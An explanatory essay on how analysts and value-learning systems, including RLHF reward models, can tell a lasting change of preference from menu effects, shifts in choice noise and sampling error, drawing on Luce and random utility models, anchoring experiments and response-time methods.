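# Telling preference change from menu effects and noise in repeated choices

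## Choices, menus and the models value learners use

A value learner is a system that estimates a person's preferences from their choices and acts on the estimate. One example is a hotel-booking site that reorders its listings after each booking. Another is the training process behind most chatbots, in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards the kind of answer they pick. People's choices shift over time for several reasons. The person's preferences may have changed, or the site may have offered different options. The shift may also be random variation, or the site may have shown the options to a different set of people. A learner that confuses these causes can act on a preference nobody has, and an auditor who confuses them cannot tell whether the system changed anyone's preferences.

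### From a choice to an estimate

To learn from a choice, a system needs a model of how people choose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that much of the earlier work on learning from people shares one form. The learner starts from the menu, the set of options open to the person on that occasion, and maps each option to an outcome whose value it can compute. It assumes that the person chooses approximately the best option and is more likely to choose a better option than a worse one. Then it uses Bayes' rule to weight each hypothesis about the person's preferences by how probable the person's choice would be if that hypothesis were true.

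Someone who switches off a robot, for instance, chose between switching it off and leaving it alone. The learner treats the act as evidence that the person valued stopping the robot more than whatever it was about to do. The learner has to infer this menu of options. It also has to infer the menu when someone demonstrates a task, where the options are everything the person might have done instead. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the menu can make the inference worse. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies their framework to demonstrations, comparisons and off-switches.

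People can choose differently when offered the same menu again. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, cite a 1997 experiment in which 11 of 12 subjects did not repeat their choice when given the same options again. Their theory attributes such variation to limits on attention and reasoning. For comparisons of chatbot answers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, cultural context, time pressure and ambiguity as further sources of variation, and notes that two reasonable annotators (the people who do the comparing) may disagree.

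The models therefore predict probabilities. The choice probability P(x | A) is how often people choose option x from menu A. The choices can come from one person choosing many times or from many people choosing once each. A value of 0.5 may therefore describe a hundred people who all waver, or fifty who always want x and fifty who never do.

### The Luce model

The simplest model of P(x | A) comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who published it in the late 1950s. Each option x has a fixed positive weight w(x), and people choose in proportion to the weights:

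P(x | A) = w(x) / Σ w(y), where the sum runs over every option y in A.

An option of weight 3 on a menu with options of weight 2 and 1 has a choice probability of one half. Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling every weight leaves the probabilities unchanged. If w(x) = exp(u(x)), then u(x) is the option's utility, and economists call this the logit model. Robotics researchers usually write exp(β·r(x)), where r is the reward and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high β they almost always choose the best option. A higher β therefore means a smaller noise scale, which is how strongly random variation, rather than utility differences, governs choice.

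Dividing one choice probability by another cancels the sum:

P(x | A) / P(y | A) = w(x) / w(y) = exp(u(x) − u(y)).

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the menu, so the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and any learner that uses the formula assumes it. Luce started from an axiom that the probability of choosing x from a large menu equals the probability of choosing something from a given part of the menu that contains x, times the probability of choosing x from that part alone. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) restates his theorem that the axiom and the formula are equivalent so long as every option has some chance against every other, and that the axiom is also equivalent to menu-independent odds. In 1977, Luce thought that the axiom's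 greatest strength was perhaps as "a canon of probabilistic rationality", which is different from describing what people do.

With two options the formula becomes

P(x | {x, y}) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))),

which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model, after a paper of 1952. Much of the training of language models rests on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. An algorithm then adjusts a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number, until the formula assigns high probability to the marks the annotators made. In the terms of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this is a two-option logit fitted by maximum likelihood, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes it as the most common way to train a reward model.

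The objections are also well known. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) stresses that one number per answer is a strong assumption when annotators want different things. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that human preferences can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, a pattern no set of utilities can reproduce. Luce's axiom relates a large menu to a smaller one inside it, so it is vacuous when every menu has two options, as *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out. A learner trained only on pairs therefore assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives without being trained on the larger menus that might contradict it.

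### Random utility and regularity

In a random utility model, a complete ranking of the options is drawn at random on each occasion, and the person chooses the highest-ranked option available. P(x | A) is then the total probability of the rankings that put x above everything else in A. The random draw can represent one person's changing moods or differences between people that the observer cannot see.

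The Luce model is a random utility model. Each option gets a utility u(x) plus a random amount, drawn independently for each option from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail). Choosing the option with the highest total gives exactly the Luce probabilities. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) trace independence of irrelevant alternatives to the independence of those random amounts, and note that this model, also called the logit, is the only random utility model with that property. If the random amounts for two options rise and fall together, a third option can change the odds between them.

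Every random utility model satisfies regularity: adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. Suppose a new option d is added to a menu A that contains x. Any ranking that puts x at the top of A ∪ {d} also puts x at the top of A. So every ranking that counts towards P(x | A ∪ {d}) also counts towards P(x | A), which is therefore at least as large.

### The red bus and the blue bus

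A 1960 example by the economist Gérard Debreu separates the Luce model from random utility models in general. A commuter can travel by train, red bus or blue bus, and is equally likely to choose either option from any pair. The Luce model must then give all three the same weight, so each is chosen one third of the time when all three are on the menu. Adding a second bus that differs only in color therefore reduces the train's share from one half to one third.

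If the commuter does not care about colour, probabilities of 1/2 for the train and 1/4 for each bus are far more believable. A random utility model can produce them. Suppose four rankings each have probability 1/4: train, red, blue; train, blue, red; red, blue, train; and blue, red, train. Choices from every pair then split evenly, and choices from the full menu split 1/2, 1/4, 1/4. Adding the blue bus changes the odds of train against red bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. It does not raise the share of either existing option, so regularity still holds.

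Gul and colleagues give a more extreme example. When travellers choose between the train and any one of three buses, 60 per cent take the bus. When all three buses are offered alongside the train, 60 per cent still take a bus, 20 per cent on each. A Luce model fitted to the pairwise choices would predict that 82 per cent take a bus.

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a route to a goal on a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw two equally short routes, one to the left of the obstacle and one to the right, and 47.5 per cent went left. Another group saw the same two routes plus two more short ones on the right. The Luce model predicted that the left route's share would drop to 23 per cent, but 41 per cent chose it, and the researchers rejected the Luce prediction. Their alternative model, which discounts options for being similar to others,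 predicted no drop. With only 37 people in the second group, the result was not statistically distinguishable from that prediction.

This error also affects inference. Under the odds formula, the first group's choices imply that the left route's utility is 0.10 below the right route's, while the second group's choices imply that it is about 0.73 above that of the average right-hand route. A Luce learner fitted to the first group's choices and then the second's would infer a strong shift in preference towards the left route, although the experimenters had changed only the number of routes on the right.

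### Two hotels and a third

The same difficulty arises in a simpler setting. A booking site offers two hotels. X is cheap and far from the centre, while Y is expensive and central. In January, 100 travellers split evenly between them. In June, the site also offers D, which is as far out as X but more expensive than X. Of 100 travellers that month, 60 choose X, 38 choose Y and 2 choose D.

| Hotel | January | June, if Luce weights had stayed fixed | June, under any fixed random utility model | June, observed |
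|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 49 | 48 to 50 | 60 |
| Y | 50 | 49 | 48 to 50 | 38 |
| D | not offered | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two middle columns use January's even split as the true split and give D its observed share. Under the Luce model, D draws equally from X and Y because their weights are equal. A general random utility model doesn't specify which product D takes customers from, though the bus example suggests that a poor copy of X would take them from X. Neither model allows X's share to rise when D is added. X's rise from 50 to 60 percent violates regularity, so if these percentages are the true long-run ones, a fixed distribution of rankings cannot have produced them.

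The difference has four possible explanations. Some travellers' preferences may have changed lastingly: they ranked Y above X in January, now rank X above Y, and would book X even if the site removed D. There may be an attraction effect, in which an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles. D would then be a decoy that makes X look like good value, and the even split would return once the site dropped D. The difference may be noise, since two samples of a hundred from an unchanged population seldom match exactly. Or the June travellers may be different people. If the site showed the longer menu mainly to visitors who had searched for low prices, X would gain bookings without anyone having changed their mind.

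A learner built on the Luce model cannot compare these four. It estimates the utility gap between X and Y as the logarithm of their odds. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) traces this method to work on the logit model in the 1940s. In January the gap is ln(50/50) = 0. In June it is ln(60/38), or about 0.46, so the learner infers that X has gained 0.46 on Y. D's two bookings do not enter that ratio and affect only the estimate for D itself, which is 3.4 below X.

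Under this model, only a change in the weights or chance can explain a shift in the odds between X and Y. Independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out any influence of D on those odds, and a different group of people cannot explain the shift because the model has a single set of weights for everybody.

How much of the rise a learner attributes to chance depends on its design. A learner that holds utilities constant over the whole period pools the bookings, 110 of X and 88 of Y, estimates a gap of ln(110/88), about 0.22, and treats both months as random departures from it. A learner that estimates each month separately reports the full rise of 0.46. Chance is a plausible explanation at this sample size. If all 200 travellers choose independently, the standard error of the rise is √(1/50 + 1/50 + 1/60 + 1/38), about 0.29, and an unchanged population would produce a shift of at least 0.46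 in either direction about one time in nine.

More data would remove only that doubt. With 10,000 travellers in each month and the same percentages, the shift would be about sixteen standard errors, and the Luce learner would report a change of preference with near certainty, even if D had caused the whole shift.

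## What a lasting change of preference is

Whether that report would be wrong depends on what counts as a change of preference. A lasting preference change is a change in how a person ranks the same options that persists while the menu and the circumstances stay fixed. To make this exact, write P_t(x | A, c) for the probability that a person picks x from menu A on date t in circumstances c, where c covers such things as her mood, what she knows and how the site lays out its page. Say that she ranks x above y if she picks x more often. Her preference between the two has changed lastingly between dates s and t if

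P_s(x | A, c) > P_s(y | A, c) and P_t(x | A, c) < P_t(y | A, c),

with the same A and c throughout, and if the second inequality still holds at later dates. Anyone who applies this has to say how much later: a month may do for snacks, but hardly for hotels. A traveller who goes from booking X nine times in ten to six times in ten has not changed her ranking. She still puts X first, and may only be choosing with less care.

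### Five hard cases

**A passing mood.** A tired traveller books the nearest hotel and regrets it in the morning. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) treats hunger and moods as states of the world, so an option describes what the person would get in each state. On that view, someone who wants dinner at eight but not at nine has had the same preference all along, which is to eat when hungry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences instead ties shifts in blood sugar and hormones closely to preference change. The disagreement makes no difference here for moods, because they pass, but it matters for ageing. A woman of sixty cannot return to being thirty. Since c can contain only conditions that are able to return, a taste that fades with age has changed lastingly.

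**Learning that a hotel is noisy.** Suppose the traveller values a quiet night at X at 10, a noisy one at 2, and a night at Y at 7. While she thinks X has a one in ten chance of being noisy, it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 to her, and she books it. Then she reads in a review that there is a nightclub next door. She now puts the chance of noise at nine in ten, so X is worth only 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. She books Y from then on, although her three valuations have not changed. If she heard that the nightclub had closed, she would book X again. What she knows belongs in c, so this is not a lasting change of preference.

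News can alter tastes too. Someone who reads about a hotel fire may avoid high floors for years, even in buildings she knows to be safe. Correcting her beliefs would not restore her old ranking, so this is a lasting change of preference. Some economists doubt that such cases exist. Stigler and Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, combined with changes in prices and income, could explain addiction, habits, fashions and the effects of marketing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, models of belief-driven change work under fairly strong constraints, so it is doubtful that they can represent every change. Distinguishing learning from a change of taste using choices alone requires further assumptions.

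A new habit can be a lasting change of preference. Suppose an employer books a traveller into Y for six months, and afterwards she books it for herself. If she would now pick Y from the old menu in the old conditions, her preference has changed, even if repetition caused the change. If she picks Y only because the site now shows a "book again" button, her preference has not changed, and she will stop picking it when the button is removed. The conditions held fixed, c, cannot include her past stays, because everyone's past grows longer and an analyst who held it fixed could never find a change in anyone.

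**A change in attention.** Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be run over. Similarly, a traveller who stops booking Y after the site moves it to the second page may have overlooked it without ranking it any lower. We can check by comparing her choices on two dates when she has noticed both hotels. If those choices agree, her preference is the same, however long the oversight lasts.

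**A changed response to decoys.** Suppose a traveller offered only hotels X and Y books Y 55 per cent of the time in both January and June. When the inferior hotel D is also listed, she books Y 55 per cent of the time and X 45 per cent in January, but X 60 per cent and Y 40 per cent from June onwards. Her choices pass the test for a lasting change on the three-hotel menu but not on the two-hotel menu. It seems best to say that her ranking of X and Y is the same and her response to menus has changed. Causing that change may be serious, but an auditor who showed her only the longer list would mistake it for a new liking for X. The inequalities therefore have to hold on more than one menu that contains both options.

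### When the menu ought to matter

The verdict on decoys assumes that D should not affect the choice between X and Y. Other menu effects are sensible. Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as her objectives, values or norms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of his best-known case. Erna is a dinner guest who can have the last apple in the basket or nothing. She is polite and takes nothing. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. So

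P(apple | {apple, nothing}) = 0, but P(apple | {apple, orange, nothing}) = 1.

Adding the orange raises the apple's probability from zero to one. This is the largest possible violation of regularity, and no fixed random utility model over these three options can produce it. Erna likes apples but dislikes taking the last piece of fruit, so she chose differently without making a mistake or changing her mind. A learner that observed her at both dinners but ignored what was in the basket would record a complete reversal of her preference.

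In another case from the same entry, a visitor would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but hurries away when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. He has learned something about the friend from the longer menu. A traveller may likewise lose interest in a hotel on seeing that it also rents rooms by the hour. An option's value can also depend on what the person turns down, as with fasting, which requires having food to refuse.

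One repair is to describe the options more fully. If "the last apple" and "an apple, leaving an orange" count as different options, Erna ranks them consistently. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that if the description included every feature of the occasion, each option would appear in only one decision, and past choices would be no guide to other decisions. They suggest keeping a feature only if it would stay the same when somebody else made the decision for the person. This test keeps the colour of a car but excludes the moment of choosing. It also excludes Erna's scruple about taking the last apple, because being handed it would not be greedy. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to draw the line elsewhere.

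Another defence of the consistency conditions is that they were meant only for menu changes that carry no information about the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* questions whether anyone can identify those changes without relying on similar conditions. In practice, somebody has to decide, before looking at the choices, which features of a menu the person has reason to care about.

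### The objection that people construct preferences as they choose

All this supposes that Erna and the travellers have rankings in the first place. Many psychologists doubt it, and their doubt can be set out as an argument:

1. A preference can change only if there is a ranking that exists before the person chooses and does not depend on the menu or the occasion.
2. If people chose by consulting such a ranking, details with no bearing on the options would move their choices only at random.
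3. In experiments, such details move choices systematically.
4. People must therefore work out an answer when they need one, from whatever is to hand.
5. Their later answers look orderly because they remember the earlier ones and stay in line with them, so the order is no evidence of a ranking underneath.
6. Hence there is no menu-free preference to change, and an apparent change is a new occasion producing a new answer.

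The best-known evidence comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), which reported on 55 business students at MIT. The students saw six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, they first said whether they would buy it for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random device decided which of the two answers could lead to a real sale. The digits gave no information about the products, but they affected the stated values of all six.

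| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Another experiment by Ariely and colleagues bears on the fifth premise. Forty-four students heard three different unpleasant sounds and, before pricing each one, said whether they would hear it again for a suggested sum. For some students the sums rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents, and for the others they fell from 90 to 50 to 10. By the third sound everyone had seen the same three sums, but those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started at 10 asked for 45. The first sum had a stronger effect than the latest one. Sarah Lichtenstein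 and Paul Slovic included the paper in *The Construction of Preference*, their collection of work on this view.

Later attempts to repeat the effect make the third premise less secure. In 2012, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the findings up to 2019 as inconsistent. However, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that the results of one supposed non-replication agreed entirely with the original. Irrelevant numbers probably do change valuations sometimes, but a threefold difference is not a reliable estimate of how much.

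Even if the effects are as large as reported in 2003, they do not support the conclusion. The vast majority of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the lesser one, whatever their number. In a further experiment with 90 students, those whose number was above the median asked for an average of $5.76 to listen to an unpleasant noise, while those below it asked for $3.55. The students then ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus, and their number made no difference to the ranking. They seem not to have known how much these things were worth to them in money.

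Comparisons between unlike goods look less stable. The lowest fifth offered more for the book than for the rare wine and every other fifth offered less, but each group had about eleven people, so this could easily be chance. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported cases in which people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. This is a problem for the hotel example. X is cheap and Y is central, so choosing between them means trading money against location, and people may have no fixed view on how to do that.

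### Discovered preferences

The economist Charles Plott offered a different account of unstable choices in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). In his "discovered preference hypothesis", people have coherent preferences but may not act on them when a task is unfamiliar, because they are then open to many kinds of bias. With practice and enough at stake, they arrive at considered choices that reflect what they wanted all along. Plott would accept the third premise and reject the fourth. If he is right, a newcomer whose bookings drift for a few weeks and then settle has been learning what she prefers, and her preference has not changed, just as it did not change when she learned about the noisy hotel.

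If the hypothesis is right, people pushed in different directions at the start should drift back together. Ariely and colleagues tested this. In one experiment, 132 people priced an unpleasant sound nine times, and the gap between those who had started from 10 cents and those who had started from 50 did not close. When 53 students bid against one another in small auctions, the bids converged within each group, but on an arbitrary level particular to that group. Plott could answer that 25 minutes of unpleasant sound is not much experience. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls experiments in which he and his colleagues gave people repeated practice for real money, sometimes in markets, and found that violations of the standard theory of choice under risk often persisted.

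Sugden also prints emails from 2015 in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a critic of Plott's hypothesis, made a more modest proposal. Kahneman suggested that people often feel that one of their conflicting choices, such as the one they made calmly, better expresses their "true self", but that sometimes they have no such feeling and are simply dumbfounded. Sugden doubts that people's judgements about their true selves are very stable. Bernheim and Rangel also note a logical difficulty with asking people to choose between their own choices. Their answer is another choice, made in its own circumstances, and one could keep asking for further choices about each answer without reaching a natural stopping point.

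### Rankings that hold across situations

Bernheim and Rangel's own proposal does not assume a hidden ranking. They pair each menu with an "ancillary condition", a feature of the occasion that may affect the choice but should not count in judging what is good for the person. Examples are an anchor, a default or the order of a list. Option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any menu and any condition that the analyst admits as relevant. Where choices conflict, the relation ranks neither option above the other.

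The relation P* cannot contain a cycle. Suppose x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and offer the person all three options. She never takes y when x is available, z when y is available, or x when z is available, so any choice she makes is a contradiction.

A student might pay $16 for the keyboard after a low anchor and $56 after a high one. She clearly prefers the keyboard to $10 and clearly prefers $60 to the keyboard, but she has no ranking for sums between $16 and $56. If her range a year later runs from $30 to $70, she has acquired a ranking for sums between $16 and $30, where she now always takes the keyboard, and lost one for sums between $56 and $70. Her preference has not reversed at any sum, since that would require the bottom of the new range to lie above the top of the old one. The sixth premise is therefore too strong, because a person can construct many of her answers on the spot and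 still have some rankings firm enough to change.

The criterion has drawbacks for detecting change. "Never" is too strict for people who waver, since one stray booking of Y is enough to cancel a ranking of X above Y. Choice probabilities would need a looser criterion, such as x being chosen more often than y in every admitted situation. The criterion also fails to rank an apple above nothing for Erna unless the analyst describes the last apple separately. Bernheim and Rangel list the time of choice among their ancillary conditions, so if an analyst pools January and June, a traveller who has truly switched from Y to X looks like someone with no ranking of the two. To find the change, the analyst has to work out the relation separately for each period and compare the results.

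They also let analysts drop choices that a person made while misperceiving the menu, provided there is evidence of this, such as a simple test of what she knew. Dropping choices can only increase the number of rankings that fit the rest, so it is tempting to drop too many.

### What has to stay the same

To compare a traveller's ranking of X and Y on two dates, then, one has to offer her the same menus on both dates, and preferably more than one menu. X and Y must still be the same hotels at the same prices, in the sense that matters to her. She should know the same things about them, notice both, and be in a similar state. Given the anchoring results, whatever the site showed her just before the choice, including any prices, should match as well.

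How consistently people choose also depends on the setting. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 1,055 supermarket customers in China who also took part in an experiment on risky investments. How consistently someone shopped for food did not correlate with how consistently they invested, and consistency in the supermarket varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. Comparing a booking in January with a survey answer in June is therefore a poor way to detect a change of preference, even if both concern the same two hotels.

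No two occasions match in every respect, so the analyst has to choose in advance which conditions must match and defend that choice. The list leaves out the calendar date and what the person has experienced between the dates, including everything the site has shown her, because any cause of a lasting change would be part of that experience.

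## Choice noise and the false preference changes it produces

Of all the conditions that ought to match between two dates, care is among the hardest to hold fixed. A listener choosing songs on a quiet evening mostly picks the ones she likes best. In the car, with her eyes on the road, she is more likely to take whatever comes. In the two-option Luce model her care enters as a number b, the inverse of the noise scale, which multiplies the difference in utility:

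P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(u_x − u_y))).

Suppose she likes x better than y by one unit of utility. When b rises from 0.5 to 1, the share of the time she picks x rises from 62 to 73 per cent, although she likes both songs as much as before.

The logarithm of the odds (log-odds) of choosing x over y is b(u_x − u_y), so choices between x and y identify only the product of b and the utility gap. A gap of 2 with b at 0.5 leads to x being chosen 73 per cent of the time, as does a gap of 1 with b at 1. A million more choices would give a more precise estimate of that percentage but would not separate b from the utility gap.

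*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) explains that multiplying the utility weights and the noise scale b by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged, so analysts usually fix b and estimate only the weights. This is harmless within one dataset but can mislead when comparing two dates. If only the noise has halved between them, an analyst who sets b to 1 both times will report that the listener's preference for x has doubled.

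Chatbot training has the same problem. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the noise scale differ between prompts, and shows that choices between two answers reveal only the reward gap divided by that scale. If 62 per cent of annotators prefer one answer, that answer may be slightly better and the annotators careful, or much better and the question confusing.

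*Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) describes another convention, which is to fix the weight on one attribute, such as price, and estimate the scale. If price is fixed, the other weights are expressed in money. If a traveller would pay $20 more for a central hotel, the $20 is a ratio of two weights, so the scale b cancels out. Money values can therefore show whether her priorities have changed even if she now chooses more carefully. They can still be misread, because after a pay rise she may mind prices less, and then all her money values rise together.

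### What a change of scale cannot do

Since b is positive, changing it cannot make someone who is more likely to choose x over y become more likely to choose y. It can only move the probability towards or away from one half. It also multiplies the log-odds of every pair by the same factor, so the ratios between the log-odds stay the same. Take three songs, A, B and C, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0.

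| Pair | First chosen, b = 0.5 | First chosen, b = 1 | First chosen, b = 0.5, after C loses one unit of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 62% | 73% | 62% |
| B or C | 62% | 73% | 73% |
| A or C | 73% | 88% | 82% |

Doubling b changes all three percentages, but the log-odds of A against C remain twice those of A against B. If C instead loses a unit of utility, the log-odds of A against B stay the same and those of A against C become three times as large as them. An analyst with several pairs can therefore plot the later log-odds against the earlier ones. A pure change of scale puts the points on a straight line through the origin, so a point well off the line needs another explanation. A listener who had come to care twice as much about every difference between songs would produce the same line, but she would still rank the songs in the same order, so her preference would not have changed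 in the sense defined above.

The test assumes that one value of b covers every pair, but some pairs are harder to compare than others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) contrasts models in which only the utility gap matters with models that also include the difficulty of the comparison. If practice made only some comparisons easier, the points would move off the line without any change in utility. In the paper's analysis, though, differences between people were enough to explain the departures from the simpler models well.

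Differences between people also undermine the rule about majorities. Suppose that 60 listeners out of 100 like x slightly better than y, by 0.5, while the other 40 like y much better, by 3. With b at 1, x gets only 39 per cent of the choices, because the larger group often picks y and the smaller group rarely picks x. With b at 5, x gets 55 per cent, so the majority switches although nobody's utilities have changed. The rule is therefore reliable for one person choosing many times, but not for a crowd in which each person chooses once.

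### Lopsided noise and response times

Even for one person, the rule depends on the shape of the noise. In the logit model, the random part of the utility difference is symmetric, so it favours x as often and as strongly as it favours y. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) restates a result long known to specialists. Without an assumption of this kind, choice shares don't reveal which of any two options a person prefers, in the sense of which has the higher average utility.

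Their example is a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with a probability of one in twenty. An amount m gives the person utility m^α, and her taste for risk varies between occasions, with α equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. She takes the lottery whenever α is above 1, which is 40 per cent of the time. The lottery's expected utility exceeds that of the sure payment by 2.31 when α is 1.4, but falls short by only 0.83 when α is 0.4. Averaged over all values of α, it is higher by about 0.05. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that she prefers the sure payment, because she chooses it 60 per cent of the time.

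So if a person's noise became lopsided between two dates, the option she picks more often could change while her average utilities stayed the same. Whether that counts as a change of preference depends on whether a ranking is defined by what she picks more often, as in this account, or by average utility. But a ranking by average utility can depend on which outcome's utility is held fixed. The example holds the utility of the sure payment at 1 in every mood. If the utility of winning 20 is held at 1 instead, the average favours the sure payment by about 0.05, which agrees with her choices.

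Response times offer a way round the assumption about shape. People tend to decide faster when the options are further apart in value, a regularity that psychologists have found in judgements of numbers and colours as well as in choices about money. Let p be the share of choices that go to x, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the fractions of the x choices and y choices that the person has made within t seconds. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x has at least as high an average utility as y, whatever the shape of the noise, if

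p · F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_y(t) for every t.

The method counts the choices made within one second, within two seconds and so on, and checks that x is never behind y. A lopsided distribution like the one in the example would show up in the response times, because large differences in favour of y would produce quick choices of y. With the lottery, about a fifth of all choices would be lottery choices made faster than any choice of the sure payment. The sure payment would be behind in the early counts but ahead in the final one, so the method would reach no conclusion rather than a wrong one.

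The proof assumes that response time depends on how far apart the options are in value on that occasion. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the proof still holds when the timing contains some independent error. A website that puts one option under the user's thumb breaks the assumption, because people will choose that option faster for reasons unrelated to its value.

Response times are more informative under a more specific model, such as the drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence for x over y builds up at an average rate v, called the drift, with random noise added. The person chooses x when the total reaches +a, or y when it reaches −a. The log-odds of choosing x are then 2av, and the average decision time is (a/v) · tanh(av). If a and v are both 0.5, the person chooses x 62 per cent of the time. Doubling a, so that the person waits for more evidence, raises this to 73 per cent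 and makes the average decision almost four times as long. Doubling v instead also gives 73 per cent, but shortens the average decision by about 6 per cent. Response times therefore let researchers distinguish greater caution from a stronger drift when choices alone do not.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) develops estimators that use response times, and notes that experiments often have time stamps even when they weren't designed to study response times. For chatbots, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only an unfamiliar person's pairwise choices cannot in general adapt to that person's rewards, and that adding response times removes this limitation. However, the proof assumes that everyone has the same boundaries and the same amount of jitter, and one would expect both to vary with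 how carefully someone chooses.

According to *ResponseRank* (2025), researchers often model the drift as β(u_x − u_y), which is again the product of a scale and a utility gap. If a listener starts paying closer attention, her β may double, and we couldn't tell this from a doubling of the gap, even with both her choices and her response times.

### Choices compared with valuations

Changing the question can also change the amount of noise. An experimenter can ask someone to choose between a sure $14 and a coin toss for $30, or ask her what sure sum she would value as much as the coin toss. An answer below $14 implies that she prefers the sure $14. Since Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's work in 1971, experimenters have repeatedly found that more people choose the safer option than their valuations imply. Many psychologists count this as further evidence that people construct their preferences.

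In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show that stable preferences can produce the same pattern. Suppose the coin toss is worth $16 to someone, and her answers vary around this figure in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of $2 when she states a value and $4 when she chooses. She will state a value below $14 about 16 per cent of the time and choose the sure $14 about 31 per cent of the time. She looks more cautious when choosing only because her choices are noisier.

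The usual test, whether the two percentages are equal, is therefore a poor one. If the noise is only required to average zero, stable preferences can produce any pair of percentages. If the noise is also symmetric, one person's two percentages must fall on the same side of 50. The same holds for a group if preferences are also symmetric around their average and independent of the noise.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these weaker tests to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 from two recent papers. In 70 to 80 per cent of them, people looked more cautious when choosing, as the standard view predicts. But even under the strictest of these assumptions, only 20 per cent of the older experiments and 12 per cent of the recent ones departed from what stable preferences allow by more than sampling error could explain.

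The recent papers also include choices and valuations from the same people, which allows a sharper test. Assuming bell curves throughout, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable average preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of experiments. Choices were more cautious than valuations in roughly half the groups and less cautious in the other half. So something seems to shift between the two tasks, but it is not the general caution in choosing that the older literature described. A rejection could also mean that the bell-curve assumption was wrong. Either way, the result is another reason not to compare bookings on one date with survey answers on another.

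### How many choices it takes

Everything so far has concerned true probabilities, and samples add an error of their own. In the hotel example, X's share rose from 50 bookings in 100 to 60 in 100. The standard test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (0.60 − 0.50) / √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.4.

The conventional 5 per cent threshold is 1.96, so chance remains a plausible explanation, as it was for the odds between X and Y.

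A failure to reach the threshold is weak evidence that nothing changed. If the true probabilities were 50 and 60 per cent, samples of 100 would detect the difference only about 29 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, one needs about

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.10² ≈ 390

choices in each group. For a rise from 50 to 55 per cent the figure is nearly 1,600. Small samples also exaggerate the changes they do detect. If the first sample of 100 splits evenly, the second has to reach at least 64 before the test calls the difference significant, so a true rise of ten points can pass only by looking like a rise of fourteen or more.

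These calculations assume that the choices are independent. A hundred clicks from ten people give less information about the population than one click from each of a hundred people, and an analyst who treats them as equivalent will too often mistake random variation for a change in preference. Testing each person separately also produces false positives. Among 1,000 users whose preferences are perfectly stable, a test at the 5 per cent level will flag about 50.

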